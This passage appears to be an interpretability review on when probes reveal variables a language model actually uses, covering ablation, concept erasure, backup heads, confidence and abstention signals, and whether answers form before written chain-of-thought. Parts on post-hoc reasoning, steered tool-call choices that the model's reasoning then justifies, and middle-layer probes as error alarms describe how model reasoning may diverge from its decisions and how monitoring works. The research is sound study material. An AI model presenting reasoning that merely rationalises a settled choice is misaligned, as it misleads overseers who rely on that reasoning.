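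An intervention can fail because the probe is too weak. *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing* (2026) reports ablations of directions associated with models flipping their answers. Ablating two directions with probe scores of 0.632 and 0.710 had no effect on behaviour, while ablating one with a score of 0.778 reduced flips by 4.8 percentage points. Even the weakest probe beat a proper control with shuffled labels, so its direction carried some information about the flips. Each direction came from a different model, so other differences between the models may also explain the results. Weak probes can't explain Xun's null results, because the probes there were nearly perfect.

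### A noisy variable beside an exact copy

A probe can miss the variable a model uses even with unlimited data and no quiet directions. In the four-number network, layer 1 wrote two exact copies of the class c, and only a affected the answer. Suppose that a is now a noisy copy:

a = c + e

b = c

z = 2a

Here e is +0.5 or −0.5 at random. The noise never changes the sign of a, so the network still answers correctly every time. A least-squares probe that predicts c from a and b after layer 1 minimises

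(w_a + w_b − 1)² + 0.25w_a²

The first term is zero whenever the weights add up to 1, and the second is zero only when w_a is 0, so the probe puts all its weight on b, which no later layer uses. The probe predicts the class perfectly, but an interchange or ablation along its direction doesn't change the answer, even though the variable it was meant to test controls the answer through a.

Regularisation helps here too. With λ/n = 1, the weights become 0.29 on a and 0.36 on b, because spreading the weight over two correlated numbers costs less than putting it all on one. If the noise is the same in both runs, an interchange along the new direction moves z by 3.5, compared with a total effect of 4. The probe now reads the class less accurately and steers the answer much better. (The swap also changes b, so success would not show which copy matters.)

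Haufe and others described the underlying problem in 2014 for brain recordings. A decoder's weights are a filter, chosen to extract a signal from noisy channels, and a filter can ignore a channel that carries the signal. To find how the channels change with the signal, they multiplied the weights by the covariance matrix of the data and called the result the pattern. In the toy network, the filter is (0, 1) in the coordinates (a, b), and the pattern is (1, 1), which includes a. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* shows that the pattern for the covariance-adjusted probe is proportional to the difference between the class averages. So when steering along a probe fails, steering along that difference is an easy second test.

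### Brackets that the model has already matched

Removing a variable can also fail to change a decision because the removal comes too late. Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026), in *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, trained small transformers on sequences of nested brackets such as "([{}])". To close a bracket correctly, the network has to find the most recent one that is still open. The transformers had two layers with one attention head each, and the basic task used 20 kinds of bracket, nested up to 10 deep. The transformers closed distant brackets correctly in at least 98.2% of cases.

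The researchers trained probes to predict two properties of this structure, depth (the number of brackets currently open) and the distance between two brackets in the nesting tree. The depth probe's predictions had a correlation of 0.67 with the true depth, and the distance probe's correlation was 0.35. Removing the depth directions from the residual stream had almost no effect on accuracy. Removing the two main distance directions had no effect either, although removing two random directions lowered accuracy by about 20 percentage points.

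The network's second attention layer matches the brackets. At each closing bracket, it puts at least 98% of its attention on the correct opening bracket. Blocking that connection lowered accuracy by about 97 percentage points in harder versions of the task, while blocking a random connection lowered it by 1.4.

Sharma and colleagues summarise this as a dissociation between what can be decoded and what the model uses, but one of their own tests complicates that summary. They removed the probe-aligned directions from the queries and keys that attention compares, then recomputed the attention weights. Removing 8 of the 64 dimensions lowered attention to the correct bracket by 0.78, and removing 32 lowered it by 0.89. As the researchers acknowledge, the directions seem to help the network find the matching bracket.

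The timing probably explains the contradiction. The researchers trained the probes on states from the final layer, where attention had already matched the brackets, and they apparently removed the directions there too. Similarly, copying a in the toy network after layer 2 does nothing, because z already exists. The queries and keys come earlier, before the brackets are matched. Removing the directions from the final state tests only whether the token scores depend directly on depth or distance, and they seem not to.

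The published results of the query and key test lack a comparison with random directions, which is needed because removing half of all dimensions would disrupt most computations. They also combine the probe-aligned directions for depth and distance without separating their effects. We can reasonably conclude that the bracket networks use some of this structural information when they route attention, but not that they use depth in particular.

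### Erasures that leave the variable in place

An ablation can test whether a variable is necessary only if it removes the variable. Amnesic probing erases only linearly readable information, so later layers that read the variable in a non-linear form may still receive it almost intact.

Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024), in *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, measured how far such interventions succeed. They worked with BERT and the number of a sentence's subject, which determines whether the verb should be "lock" or "locks". After each intervention, separate probes read the altered state. An intervention is complete if the new probe's reading matches the intended one, which for a removal is 50% singular and 50% plural. It is selective if the readings for other properties stay the same. The reliability score is the harmonic mean of the two:

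reliability = 2 × completeness × selectivity / (completeness + selectivity)

These are some of the results for BERT's final layer, with each method at its most reliable strength.

| Method | What it does | Completeness | Selectivity | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INLP | Removes the property by linear projections | 0.33 | 0.78 | 0.46 |
| RLACE | Removes the property by a linear projection | 0.30 | 0.78 | 0.43 |
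| AlterRep | Switches the value linearly | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.83 |
| FGSM | Switches the value non-linearly | 0.89 | 0.40 | 0.55 |

The original amnesic-probing experiments used INLP. For a property with two values, a completeness of 0.33 means that a probe still favours one value with a probability of about 83%. After such an incomplete removal, a model that used the subject's number could often still use it. AlterRep uses the same classifiers as INLP, but moves the state across their decision boundaries instead of projecting it onto them. At most strengths, it reduced BERT's accuracy on verbs from 98.6% to almost zero. Someone who tried only a weak removal could have concluded that BERT made little use of a variable it relied on almost completely.

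The low completeness scores may exaggerate the problem. The probes that measured completeness were not trained on erased states, and no English sentence has a subject without grammatical number, so they may be unreliable on such states. Canby and colleagues raise this explanation. It is also a reason to prefer switching a value to removing it, because the switched state at least resembles one that a real sentence could produce.

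The non-linear methods were the most reliable in layers 1 to 9 of BERT's 12, and AlterRep, a linear method, was the most reliable only in the last three. A failed linear intervention in a middle layer is therefore weaker evidence that the variable is unused than the same failure near the end of the network, at least for this model and this property.

Later work improved linear erasure but did not settle what its effects mean. Dobrzeniecka and colleagues compared their projection based on class averages with LEACE, which provably removes everything a linear classifier could use to identify a property. After either erasure, a new linear probe identified grammatical relations with 14.3% accuracy, close to the 11.4% from always guessing the most common one. But BERT's word-prediction accuracy fell from 94.1% to 79.5% with the projection and only to 86.8% with LEACE. The size of the effect therefore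 depends on how the experimenter erases the property, even when a linear probe is equally accurate afterwards.

Non-linear erasure is harder than linear erasure. In controlled tests, *Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* (2025) found that existing methods either left a significant amount of information about the concept or destroyed all the other useful information in the state. According to *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026), linear methods come with proofs, while non-linear methods remove more but offer few guarantees. It proposes a non-linear method with guarantees that hold under stated conditions on the population of states. Until researchers use such methods to test whether models use a variable, a null result after erasure can rule out the use of a particular linear component, but the model may still use the variable in another form.

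### When another component does the same work

Even a complete removal can fail to change the decision if the network has a second source for the same information. Suppose that layer 2 of the toy network now adds the two copies:

z = a + b

For class +1, z is 2. Deleting either a or b lowers z to 1, which leaves the answer unchanged even though the network uses both. An experimenter who looked only at the answer would conclude that both are unused, but measuring z would show that each contributes half of it.

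A backup that acts only when the main source fails is harder to detect. Suppose layer 2 computes 2a as before, but uses 2b if a is zero. The table compares z for class +1 in all three networks.

| Deleted after layer 1 | z = 2a | z = a + b | z = 2a, or 2b if a is zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| a | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| b | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Both | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the last network, no single deletion has any effect, even on z. Deleting b alone gives the same result whether b is irrelevant, as in the original network, or a working backup. Only deleting a before b distinguishes the two cases.

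One of the transformers that Sharma and colleagues trained on subject–verb agreement behaved somewhat like the middle column. In three of four training runs, blocking the second layer's attention from the verb to its subject reduced accuracy to chance. In the fourth run, accuracy stayed above chance because the first layer had already moved some of the information from the subject to the verb. Blocking the connection in both layers destroyed performance in that run too.

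Larger models show the same kind of compensation, which researchers call self-repair. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) reported that when they ablated one attention layer, another layer compensated. In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) ablated single attention heads on ordinary text in several model families, including Pythia. They compared each head's direct contribution to the correct token's score with how far that score fell when they removed the head. If a head contributes 0.5 and the score falls by only 0.2, the rest of the network has made up the other 0.3.

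They found that this compensation was common but incomplete, and that it varied widely from one token to the next. Perhaps 30% of it came from normalisation, which divides the state by its size before the model computes the token scores. Removing a head tends to make the state smaller, so the division enlarges whatever remains, even if no other component acts as a backup.

The best-documented backups are in GPT-2 small. Three of its attention heads help it complete "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to" with "Mary". In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) report that removing all three changes the lead of "Mary" over "John", originally 2.57, by only 0.28, because eight other heads compensate. Removing both groups does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the damage from removing each group alone.

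Gong and colleagues also prove what the toy table illustrates, that a perfectly dormant backup and an irrelevant component can have the same activity, gradient and single-ablation effect in the intact model. No score built from those measurements can therefore separate them. Their method first removes the main heads, then ranks each remaining head by how much more its removal matters than it did in the intact model. This identified the eight known backups with an AUROC of 0.94, compared with 0.67 for the best ranking based on the intact model. When they started instead with other sets of three heads whose removal did similar damage, the AUROC fell to about 0.40. The method therefore depends on already knowing the main components, which a researcher who has just obtained a null result may not know.

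Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that most apparent repair comes from later components that always counteract an earlier one and stop when it is removed, rather than from dormant backups. Suppose that an earlier component adds 3 to the correct answer's lead and a later one, responding to it, subtracts 1, leaving a lead of 2. Removing the earlier component also ends the subtraction, so the lead falls to 0 rather than −1, which looks as if the later component had compensated for the loss.

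To test this, they varied the strength of the earlier signal instead of deleting it. The models had to judge statements true or false, and one or two neurons carried slightly more than half of the total effect in each of four models. A dose d of +1 leaves the signal of these neurons at its normal value, 0 removes the difference between true and false, and −1 replaces it with the value for the opposite answer. If a later component switches on only in an emergency, its contribution should stay flat and then jump. If it is a standing counterweight, its contribution E should follow a straight line:

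E(d) = E(0) + γd

where the slope γ is negative for a counterweight. Of 81 later components that the core neurons could influence, 68 had a slope clearly different from zero, and 52 of those were counterweights. Lines fitted at three doses also predicted the contributions at doses in between fairly well, with an R² of 0.65 to 0.91 depending on the model. Normalisation explained at most 4.5% of the compensation that the researchers checked, much less than Rushing and Nanda's estimate for ordinary text.

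The researchers selected the 81 components because their output weights favoured or opposed words for truth and falsity, so the proportion of counterweights among them is weak evidence about components in general. But the result still weakens the usual account of self-repair. In the GPT-2 circuit with the documented backups, seven of the ten heads the researchers could test also behaved as counterweights.

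Ahmad and colleagues also show why two ablations of the same component can give different results. If a neuron has a value of 5 for true statements and 3 for false ones, replacing either value with the midpoint, 4, removes the signal. Setting the neuron to zero instead pushes the signal for true statements past the value for "false", to a dose of −4, and strengthens the signal for false statements to a dose of +4. Zero ablation would then harm performance on true statements and improve it on false ones, and an average over both could hide much of the effect.

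## Whether the variable is formed before or after the decision

An intervention is easier to interpret if we know whether the variable existed before the decision did. A transformer computes along two axes, upwards through the layers at each position and along the text from one token to the next. The state at layer l and position t can depend on the state at layer l′ and position t′ only if

l′ < l and t′ ≤ t

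A state at layer 40 of one token can't directly influence layer 30 of the next, even though it belongs to an earlier token. But it can influence which token the model chooses, and that token enters the next position at the bottom layer, where it can affect every layer above.

A variable that forms after a decision can't control it, but forming earlier doesn't guarantee control. In the four-number network, b formed before the answer and had no effect on it. Probes also show only roughly when a variable forms, because they can miss one that isn't yet in a linear form, or compute one from its ingredients before the model does.

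### A confidence rating formed before the request

Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026), in *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, investigated when a model computes the confidence it reports. They showed Gemma 3 27B a trivia question and the answer it had given in an earlier run, and asked it to rate how likely the answer was to be correct, using one of ten phrases from "No chance" to "Almost certain". The prompt ended with a colon, and the model's rating came next.

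On one hypothesis, the model evaluates the answer only on request, at that final colon. On the other, it evaluates the answer as soon as it has processed it, stores the result and retrieves it for the rating. The natural place to store it is the newline directly after the answer. The request comes later in the prompt, so the state at the newline can't contain any response to it. (The prompt does open by announcing an answer that the model gave earlier, which could itself invite an evaluation.)

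The researchers built a steering vector from correct answers only. They took the average state for 25 answers the model had rated "Almost certain" and subtracted the average for 25 it had rated "No chance". Adding this vector at the newline raised the ratings and subtracting it lowered them, most strongly at layers 21 to 25. At the final colon, steering worked best at layers 30 to 35.

The weaker of the two main pushes changed the newline's state no more than it naturally varies between questions. The stronger push went somewhat beyond that range, although the researchers describe all their interventions as staying within it. After the stronger push, the state's cosine similarity to the original was 0.992 to 0.994, while 95% of pairs of natural states have a similarity of at least 0.998.

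To test sufficiency, they replaced each answer's token vectors with averages from other questions, which dropped the rating to the lowest class. Restoring only the newline's state at layer 25 recovered 24.3% of the lost confidence, while restoring the next token's state instead recovered none (−1.4%). Restoring the final colon's state in the last layers recovered nearly all of it, but any whole-state patch so close to the output would do the same.

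The researchers swapped newline states between questions to test whether the state holds only the content of the answer, from which later layers could work out a rating. A state from a low-confidence question lowered the rating of a high-confidence one, and the opposite swap raised the low-confidence question's rating, with the largest effects at layer 26. Swaps between questions with similar confidence brought in just as much content from another question but didn't produce these shifts.

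| Position | Can a probe read the rating? | Do interventions there change it? |
|---|---|---|
| Colon just before the answer | Weakly | No |
| Newline after the answer | Yes | Yes, most at layers 21–26 |
| Token after the newline | Yes | No |
| Final colon | Yes | Yes, most from layer 30 |

The token after the newline is a useful control because it is only one position later. A probe could read the rating there too, but steering, patching and ablation at that token had no effect.

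Attention-blocking experiments tested how information moves between the two active positions. In a short version of the prompt that asked for a digit from 0 to 9, stopping the final colon from attending to the newline changed the rating in about 21% of cases, with a peak at layers 30 to 36. Stopping the colon from attending to the question and answer changed the rating in about 10% of cases, no more than blocking its attention to the control token. Stopping the newline from attending to the answer changed the rating in about 20% of cases, with an earlier peak at layers 22 to 28. This order is consistent with information passing from the answer to the newline and then to the colon.

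The newline is probably not the only relay. In the full prompt, more than a hundred tokens separate the newline from the final colon, and blocking the direct connection between those two positions had no effect. Blocking every later token from attending to the answer changed the start of the rating in 70% of cases, and exempting only the newline reduced this to 40%. So the newline by itself can undo less than half of the disruption. The model may also evaluate the answer at tokens within the request, and blocking only the final colon's attention can't rule that out. Kumaran and colleagues call stored retrieval the dominant route, but their results show only that it is a substantial one.

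Results were similarly mixed for Magistral Small, a reasoning model. Restoring or swapping the newline's state changed the model's ratings, but replacing that state with an average had no effect, so that one position was sufficient to change the rating but not necessary for it. Probes could also read the rating from the end of the model's written reasoning, so the information could presumably reach the final colon from there.

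The stored evaluation contains more than the probabilities the model gave to the words of its answer. Six summaries of those probabilities together explained 10% of the variation in Gemma's ratings, and the newline's states explained a further 38%. This additional share peaked at about layer 40, by which point most of the information had already reached the final colon. Again, a probe worked best at a different layer from the one where the model uses the information.

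The state at the newline therefore only summarises the decision about the answer, because the model has already written the answer by then, but it at least partly controls the rating.

### Confidence, correctness and commitment

A model's evaluation of its answer after giving it may also affect what the model does with that answer. In the four-phase abstention study, models chose between answering and abstaining in a single step. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (Kumaran, 2026) separated answering from the decision to abstain. A model answered a question and then rated its confidence. In a later prompt, it saw its answer again without the rating and chose whether to commit to it or say "I don't know".

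The ratings predicted this later choice better than they predicted whether the answer was correct. Kumaran measured the difference as the AUROC for abstention minus the AUROC for correctness. Over eight models and four sets of questions, it averaged 0.16 for stated confidence, but was close to zero for confidence calculated from the answer's token probabilities.

A positive difference doesn't by itself show that the ratings track anything besides correctness. Suppose a model gives ratings of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8 equally often, each rating equals the share of answers given that rating that are correct, and the model abstains whenever the rating is below 0.5. The ratings then predict abstention perfectly, with an AUROC of 1. They predict correctness with an AUROC of only 0.75, because some low-rated answers are right and some high-rated ones are wrong. The difference is therefore 0.25, even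 though the ratings are perfectly calibrated estimates of correctness.

Kumaran deals with this problem by removing the part of the ratings that the token probabilities could predict. In the four models that answered without written reasoning, the remainder still predicted abstention (a median AUROC of 0.64) but not correctness (0.49). This step assumes that the token probabilities capture nearly all of the ratings' information about correctness. The assumption is reasonable for these four models, whose token probabilities predicted correctness better than the ratings did, but weaker for the reasoning models, whose ratings predicted it better in four of seven comparisons.

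The internal evidence comes mainly from Gemma 4 31B. A probe on the model's state just after it answered, before it saw the prompt about abstaining, predicted whether it would later abstain with an AUROC of 0.94. A probe for correctness at the same position reached about 0.66. At the end of the question, before the model answered, the probes reached 0.68 for abstaining and 0.53 for correctness. Most of the decodable information about the later choice therefore appears once the model has answered.

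The two probes' directions were almost at right angles, with a cosine similarity of −0.01. This is weaker evidence of separate variables than it may seem, because unrelated directions are nearly at right angles in a space with thousands of dimensions, and because the correctness probe was not very accurate.

To test for a causal effect, Kumaran subtracted the average state after low-rated answers from the average after high-rated ones, then removed the part that this vector shared with a similar one for token probabilities. Pushing Gemma 4's state along the remaining vector towards low confidence made the model abstain more often. Pushing it towards high confidence had a smaller effect, perhaps because the model already abstained on only about 15% of questions. Pushing the state along a vector specific to the token probabilities also changed the abstention rate.

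The vector came from the state after the answer but was applied at the last token of the later prompt, where the model makes its choice. The experiment therefore shows that the choice responds to this direction, but not that the signal normally comes from the state after the answer. Swapping that state between questions, as in the experiments on verbal confidence, would test this more directly.

Kumaran doesn't argue that the confidence report causes the later choice. The proposal is that both depend on a shared internal state:

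answer → internal state → confidence report

answer → internal state → choice to commit or abstain

The report does not influence the choice, but it summarises a state that may well control the choice. Someone who trained a probe on the reports could find that state, steer the model with it successfully and conclude that the model abstains because of its estimate of how likely it is to be correct. But on Kumaran's evidence, "readiness to commit" would be a better name for the variable.

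### Answers before and during written reasoning

A model that reasons in writing produces many tokens before its answer, and the answer could form at any point along the way. Kudo, Aoki and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Faithfully and Iteratively Compute Answers During CoT*, looked for that point using arithmetic problems such as "A=1+B, B=2+3; A=?". Given three worked examples, the models wrote out each step, including "B=5", before giving the answer, 6. They were right nearly every time.

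Before Qwen2.5-7B began to write, linear probes could read the final answer in only 17.9% of cases and the value of B in 50.5%. During the written steps, both figures rose to 100%. Probe accuracy for each value typically rose a few tokens before the model wrote that value. Eight other models showed a similar pattern.

An earlier version of the study, *Think-to-Talk or Talk-to-Think?* (Kudo, Aoki and colleagues, 2024), concluded instead that models solve one-step problems in advance. Its probes read B with 99.7% accuracy before the written steps began. The published version kept every sum in the test set out of the probe's training data, so the probe could no longer memorise that 2+3 makes 5. This change presumably explains most of the drop in accuracy to 50.5%.

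The published version also includes interventions in which Kudo and colleagues replaced all the states across one equation and four layers with states from a different problem. Replacing states in the written steps often changed the final answer to the other problem's answer, while replacing states in the original question had little effect. An intervention usually worked only in the equation the model was writing or in the last one to state a value the model needed.

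But the researchers kept the text of the written steps fixed during these tests, so the model could still read "B=5" in its own reasoning whatever they changed in the question. In the earlier version, Kudo and colleagues replaced the states at the end of "B=2+3". The final answer followed the replacement in 100% of cases when they let the model write its own steps, but in none when they made it repeat the original steps.

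So the states in the question control the answer through the text the model writes. They may do this without containing a finished result. The replaced states included the one for the last number in the sum, and changing that number would make the model write a different sum and then solve it.

The answer can often be decoded before the reasoning starts on questions that need less calculation. Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, tested five small models on judgements such as whether a sentence about sport is plausible. Probes predicted the final answer before the first word of reasoning, with an AUROC above 0.9 in 14 of 15 combinations of model and task. The AUROC was between 0.69 and 0.88 on a fourth task, logical deduction, where reasoning improved accuracy the most.

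The early answer didn't always decide the outcome. On the task of judging whether a statement contains an anachronism, the probes were nearly perfect (at least 0.988). Yet when Cox and colleagues replaced the model's correct reasoning with a misleading version, every model changed its answer more than half the time. Replacing the reasoning with an ellipsis seldom changed the answer. The early state was apparently enough to produce the answer when there was no written reasoning, but misleading reasoning could override it.

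Cox and colleagues also steered along the probes' directions, which changed answers more often than steering along random directions of the same length. However, they steered at every token after the prompt, including those where the model wrote its answer. Their result therefore shows that the direction can affect the answer, but doesn't isolate what the state before the reasoning contributes. In some steered runs, the model stated correct premises and then drew a conclusion that didn't follow from them, as we would expect if the steering had acted directly on the final words. In a model trained to reason at length, the same steering rarely changed the answer.

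Similar results exist for decisions about actions. Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, could sometimes decode whether a model would call an external tool before it had written any reasoning. Steering reversed the decision in 7% to 79% of cases, depending on the model and the benchmark, and the written reasoning often justified the new choice. In *Why2Speak*, how early the decision could be decoded depended on whether the model reasoned first. When it had to act without reasoning, a probe on the prompt predicted with an AUROC of 0.997 whether it would step in. When it reasoned first, the decision became clearly decodable only at the end of the reasoning (AUROC 0.976).

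The question's difficulty also affects how early the answer can be decoded in larger models. *Reasoning Theater* (Boppana, Ma et al., 2026) studied DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B. On general-knowledge questions, probes could predict the final answer near the start of the reasoning, well before another model could infer it from the text. On graduate-level science questions, the probes were much less accurate at first and improved as the reasoning went on. Stopping the reasoning once a probe predicted the answer with high confidence saved up to 80% of the tokens on the easier questions and 30% on the harder ones, with similar accuracy. The experiments didn't involve editing internal states, but the savings show that the models could often do without the remaining text.

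Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, cut the reasoning off after each sentence and made the model answer. Its confidence in the final answer usually jumped at one sentence, and they called the text after that sentence "epiphenomenal". To check this, they altered 20% of the numbers in reasoning about competition mathematics. The answer stayed the same in 61% of cases when they altered numbers up to the jump and removed everything after it, and in 95% when they altered only numbers after the jump.

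The comparison favours their conclusion, because in the second case the model could still read a correct version of the reasoning that had led to its answer. And when they altered half of the later numbers, the answer changed in 28% of cases, so the later text can still mislead the model even though the model rarely needs it.

An answer can also be readable inside a model without becoming its final answer. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* cites an experiment in which patching recovered the correct answer from reasoning that had ended in a wrong one. *Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought* (2026) similarly reports that, in models that reason in internal vectors instead of words, a correct answer could become readable at an intermediate step while later steps still affected the decision.

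### Knowing the answer and being about to write it

In the arithmetic study, probes could read the final answer reliably only in the equation where the model wrote it. This could mean that the model had just finished the calculation, or only that the state encoded the next token. *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* separates these possibilities using reasoning that names several candidate answers. Just before the model mentions a wrong candidate, the next name differs from the final answer, so a probe can't predict both from the same signal.

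The researchers trained the same kind of probe on each target. They used only reasoning that ended correctly, and only positions before the first mention of the correct candidate. In Qwen3.5-4B, the probe for the next name was right in 96.6% of cases, compared with 23.4% for guessing. The probe for the final answer was right in 22.1%, compared with 18.6%. (Guessing is easier for the next name because it is never the correct candidate.) They measured the difference as

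(0.966 − 0.234) − (0.221 − 0.186) ≈ 0.70

Llama-3.1-8B gave a difference of 0.575. In Qwen3.5-4B, the probe for the stated answer improved from 18.2% sixteen tokens before the name to 85.7% one token before it. Someone who tested only that last position might have concluded that the probe had found a settled decision.

A weak result for the final answer could also mean that the probe was insensitive. The researchers tested this by adding an artificial answer signal to the states, and the probe detected it even at a tenth of full strength. A strong signal of that form was therefore unlikely to be present, though the model could encode its answer in another way. *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?* (2026) similarly found that hidden states contain little information about the reasoning more than a few tokens ahead, except in tasks with a regular structure.

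The pattern didn't hold when Qwen3-8B reasoned about multiple-choice questions. A different type of probe beat a fixed guess by 63 percentage points for the final answer and by only 23 for the next option mentioned. The probe could predict the final answer even before the model had mentioned any option. The model, task, positions and probe all differed from those in the first experiment, and an attempt to vary the model and task separately failed because some probes didn't train. A probe applied to written reasoning may therefore be detecting either the final answer or the next option mentioned, and only a test of both at the same position can distinguish them.

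The researchers also tried to steer the model towards other candidates. To check the method, they first steered at the point where the model states its final answer, where effective steering should change that answer. It changed none of 400 answers. The steering did affect the network, because at earlier positions it changed the next token in 20 of 400 cases. Since the method had failed the check, they drew no conclusion from it.

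Their whole-state swap hardly affected the final answer, but it changed the next name to the intended candidate in 70.0% of cases, compared with 8.6% when the state came from a random position. They added this experiment after the steering had failed and treated it as exploratory. The effect is also largely expected, because a state taken from just before a name has to contain what the model needs to write that name.

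### What the middle layers add to the output

A similar confusion can arise between layers at a single position. A middle-layer probe that seems to detect whether the model is about to make a mistake may only be picking up an early version of the model's output confidence. Carmichael (2026) tested how much such a probe adds beyond output confidence in *Architecture Determines Observability of Transformers*.

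The probes were trained to predict the model's error on each token, which is higher when the model gave less probability to the word that actually came next. In GPT-2, a middle-layer probe's scores had a rank correlation of 0.514 with this error. The correlation fell to 0.289 after Carmichael removed the parts of both quantities that could be predicted from the model's highest token probability and the size of its state. Across 14 models, these controls removed an average of 60.3% of the original signal, so most of the probes' signal reflected the confidence of the coming output.

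A stricter control also removed whatever a small neural network could predict about the error from the final layer's state. Across the 26 models tested, the signal that survived this control tended to be stronger in models where more had survived the simpler controls. Some middle layers therefore contain information about errors that is hard to recover from the final layer. On question-answering tasks, a probe of this kind flagged 20% of cases and caught about one in eight of the confident errors that monitoring the output had missed.

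This is useful for an alarm, but Carmichael notes that it measures what a probe can extract, not what the model uses. If the model had fully used the signal to set its confidence in the next token, controlling for that confidence would have removed the signal. The part that remains after controlling for confidence could still affect which token the model prefers, or its later choices.

Results from the Pythia models suggest that a model can predict text well without this signal being linearly readable. Three training runs that shared a design of 24 layers and 16 attention heads ended with a controlled correlation of about 0.10, which Carmichael treats as no reliable signal. Runs with six other designs ended between 0.21 and 0.38. In the 1.4-billion-parameter model, one of the three, the signal was present at the earliest checkpoint measured and then disappeared as training continued, while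 the model's predictions kept improving.
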